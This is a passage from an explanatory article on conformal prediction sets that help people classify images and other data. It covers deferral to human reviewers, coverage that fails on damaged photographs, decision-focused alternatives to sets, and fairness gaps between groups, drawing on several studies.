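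Within each of these categories, the study compared photographs with smaller and larger sets. On hard ordinary photographs, people given RAPS sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged 51.5. The network's top label was right on 40% of the photographs with smaller sets and 50% of those with larger sets. The table gives the results for hard damaged photographs.

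| | Smaller sets | Larger sets |
|---|---|---|
| Average set size | 30.1 | 90.8 |
| Network alone | 0% | 10% |
| People, no help | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| People, top label | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| People, ten labels | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| People, RAPS set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

People without help beat the network by 24 and 42 percentage points on the "hard" photographs. These gaps are weaker evidence for deferral than their size suggests, because photographs counted as "hard" when the network had given the true label a low probability, which guaranteed that it would do badly on them. A deployed system can't select cases this way because the true label is unknown.

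Set size was a poor substitute for that knowledge. One group of ten easy damaged photographs had sets averaging 28.1 labels, and the network was right on all ten. The hard group with the smaller sets averaged 30.1 labels per set, and the network was wrong on all ten. A rule that deferred sets of about 30 labels would have sent both groups to people. On the easy damaged photographs, people with RAPS sets were right 79.5% of the time, so deferring those cases would have lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

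The averages over easy and hard photographs give a fairer picture of what deferral would achieve.

| Photographs | Network alone | People, no help | People, RAPS set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 53% | 73% |
| Damaged | 52% | 38% | 63% |

Sending every ordinary photograph to a person with a RAPS set would have gained nothing. Sending every damaged one would have gained 11 points but taken more than a minute of work per photograph. Sending them without the sets would have lost 14 points. The study deliberately used equal numbers of easy and hard photographs, so the gains in ordinary use could be quite different.

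The damaged photographs that were hard for the network were apparently no harder for people. Without help, people were right on about 38% of the hard ones (averaging the two groups in the first table) and 38% of all damaged photographs, so they must have done about equally well on the easy ones. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, by contrast, the cases that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people. Whether a person does relatively well on flagged cases therefore depends on the task and on what makes the cases hard for the classifier.

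Very long sets didn't always help. When the sets averaged 91 labels, people did about as well with them as without any help. On ordinary photographs, when people with RAPS sets answered wrongly, the right label was in the set 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long sets are tiring to search, though they did not measure mental effort directly.

### Why larger sets can still miss the true label

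The conformal threshold in this study came from ordinary photographs, so the coverage guarantee did not extend to damaged ones. The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues applied this threshold to 25,000 photographs with each kind of damage. The last column gives the median set size for hard photographs.

| Damage | Network's accuracy | Coverage | Median set size, hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
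| None | 82% | 96% | 15 |
| Defocus blur | 52% | 91% | 59 |
| Snow | 51% | 86% | 41 |
| Frost | 43% | 76% | 46 |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 73% | 44 |
| Glass blur | 29% | 72% | 63 |

Glass blur roughly quadrupled the median set size for hard photographs, yet the share of all sets that did not contain the true label rose from 4% to 28%.

Damage can increase both quantities because it often flattens the probabilities, which makes the sets larger, and also tends to push the true label down the ranking. The threshold still reflects how far down the true label usually ranked in ordinary photographs, so the sets may not grow enough to include the true label.

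Suppose labels are added to an APS set from most to least probable, as long as their total stays within a threshold of 0.90. For a clear photograph of a fox squirrel, the correct label has a probability of 0.88 and the next has 0.07, so the set contains only fox squirrel. After blurring, the probabilities are 0.40 for marmot, 0.30 for mink, 0.15 for weasel, 0.10 for fox squirrel and 0.05 for beaver. The first three total 0.85, and adding fox squirrel would raise that to 0.95, so the set now has three labels and excludes the correct one.

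A reviewer who trusts the stated 95% could then spend time searching a long list that doesn't contain the answer. Almost half of the participants with RAPS sets chose all their labels for damaged photographs from the sets. This rarely ruled out the true label, because 95% of the sets for damaged photographs in the experiment contained it. Hullman writes that the researchers would ideally have tested sets with a false guarantee, but that this would have required picking the photographs very selectively. The study therefore can't show how well people do when coverage drops to 72%.

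### Coverage and the goals of a decision

Prediction sets with the promised coverage may still not suit the decision a person has to make. Every miss counts equally toward coverage, but a doctor is usually far more concerned about missing a melanoma than missing psoriasis. With a calibrated probability, the doctor can take that difference into account.

A prediction set that contains psoriasis and melanoma doesn't show how probable each one is. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways a person might deal with this, and they can lead to very different decisions. A doctor who treats the labels in the set as equally likely would put the chance of melanoma at 50%. Another who knows that psoriasis is 19 times as common, and reserves 5% for labels outside the set, would put it at just under 5%. A third might prepare for the worst diagnosis in the set and refer the patient whatever the probabilities.

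Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that the third approach, planning for the worst label in the set, is the best policy for a risk-averse person who knows only the set and its coverage. Hullman and colleagues point out that there is no equivalent rule for someone who wants the best result on average. They recommend putting the needs of the decision first and then seeking as much coverage as those needs allow, but they don't conclude that people should avoid prediction sets.

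Their criticism also applies to trials that count correct labels. A reviewer might raise accuracy by five points but make things worse by missing more of the dangerous cases, or might leave accuracy unchanged but be well worth paying because they catch more of those cases.

### The best sets for human accuracy

Conformal sets are not, in general, the best prediction sets if the only goal is to help a person answer correctly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, by De Toni, Okati and colleagues, shows this for systems in which the person must choose a label from the set. An earlier experiment by Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez found that people did better under this restriction than when they could choose any label.

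The counterexample has three labels, say fox squirrel, marmot and mink, with true probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the animal is a fox squirrel, the person guesses among the three at random. If it is a marmot or a mink, the person gets it right 60% of the time and otherwise answers fox squirrel. When the prediction set leaves a label out, the person chooses among the remaining ones in the same proportions as before.

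| Set | Coverage | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| fox squirrel | 40% | 40% |
| fox squirrel, marmot | 75% | 41% |
| all three | 100% | 49% |
| marmot, mink | 60% | 60% |

The best set leaves out the most probable label, because that label causes all the confusion. The usual conformal scores add labels in order of probability, so they cannot produce this set at any error level. The set with the highest coverage also does not give the highest accuracy.

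De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find it unless P = NP. They proposed a faster method that builds a set by adding the label that most improves the person's predicted accuracy. It predicts this accuracy from the classifier's probabilities and a record of how often the person confuses each pair of labels.

The test used noisy photographs in 16 classes and simulated experts based on errors real people had made. At the highest noise level, the experts were right 60.3% of the time on their own, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with the new sets. At the lowest noise level, the new sets had no advantage. The gains might be smaller with real people, because the method used exact information about how the simulated experts behaved.

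### Unequal benefits and who gets reviewed

Average accuracy can rise while some groups gain little. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in preregistered trials with another 600 participants. The tasks were to identify people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, and emotions from recordings of speech. Some participants had no help, some saw sets built with one threshold for everyone, some saw sets built with a separate threshold for each age group or gender, and the rest saw sets built to have a chosen average size.

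Separate thresholds give every group the same coverage, which many researchers had treated as the standard of fairness. The table shows how the differences between groups changed from a single threshold to separate ones. The last column gives a ratio comparing how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer in the group that gained most and the group that gained least. A ratio of 1 means every group benefited equally.

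| Task and groups | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Speech, by gender | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. To reach 90% coverage for a group that the model classifies less accurately, calibration has to add labels to that group's sets, and larger sets help people less. In the photograph task, separate thresholds raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for younger people but lowered them by 9% for older people. The drop for older people was not statistically significant.

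Across the tasks and methods, the unequal benefits correlated with differences between groups in set size and in the share of single-label sets, but not with differences in coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set sizes across groups instead of coverage. The correlation rests on only nine combinations of task and method, and it does not prove that equal set sizes would make the benefits equal.

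*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed up the recommendation with more methods and a fourth task, predicting income, but used language models in place of human participants. On the three original tasks, the benefit was again less equal across groups with separate thresholds than with one common threshold. For speech, separate thresholds gave the better-served gender a 28% greater benefit when people did the task and a 79% greater benefit when a language model did. The follow-up is therefore better evidence about which methods are fairer than about how large the differences would be for people.

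On all four tasks, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with smaller gaps in set size and less equal under methods with smaller gaps in coverage. Liu and colleagues favour setting separate thresholds for clusters of labels instead of groups of people. This method reduced the gaps in set size and usually kept the sets helpful.

None of these experiments tested deferral, since the participants or language models answered every case. But the same differences in set size would affect who gets reviewed. Suppose a hospital defers every patient whose set doesn't have exactly one label, and doctors end up reviewing 20% of one group and 50% of another. Liu and colleagues note that Tasar (2025) proposed measuring fairness by this 30-percentage-point difference, called the deferral gap. Using a separate threshold for each group to equalise coverage would often widen the gap, by adding labels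 to the harder group's sets.

More reviews help patients only if doctors are more accurate than the classifier on the deferred cases. If doctors are right on 80% of the second group's deferred cases and the classifier on 60%, every 100 reviews add 20 correct diagnoses. If both are right on 60%, patients wait longer and the number of correct diagnoses stays the same. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would close the deferral gap but could leave more errors unreviewed in the harder group.

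The photograph trial gives some reason to review harder groups more often. People and the model were less accurate on the same age groups, but the model's accuracy varied more between groups, so people's accuracy compared best with the model's in those harder groups. Before choosing review rates, the hospital could have doctors diagnose a random sample of flagged patients from each group, with and without the prediction sets, and compare their accuracy with the classifier's.
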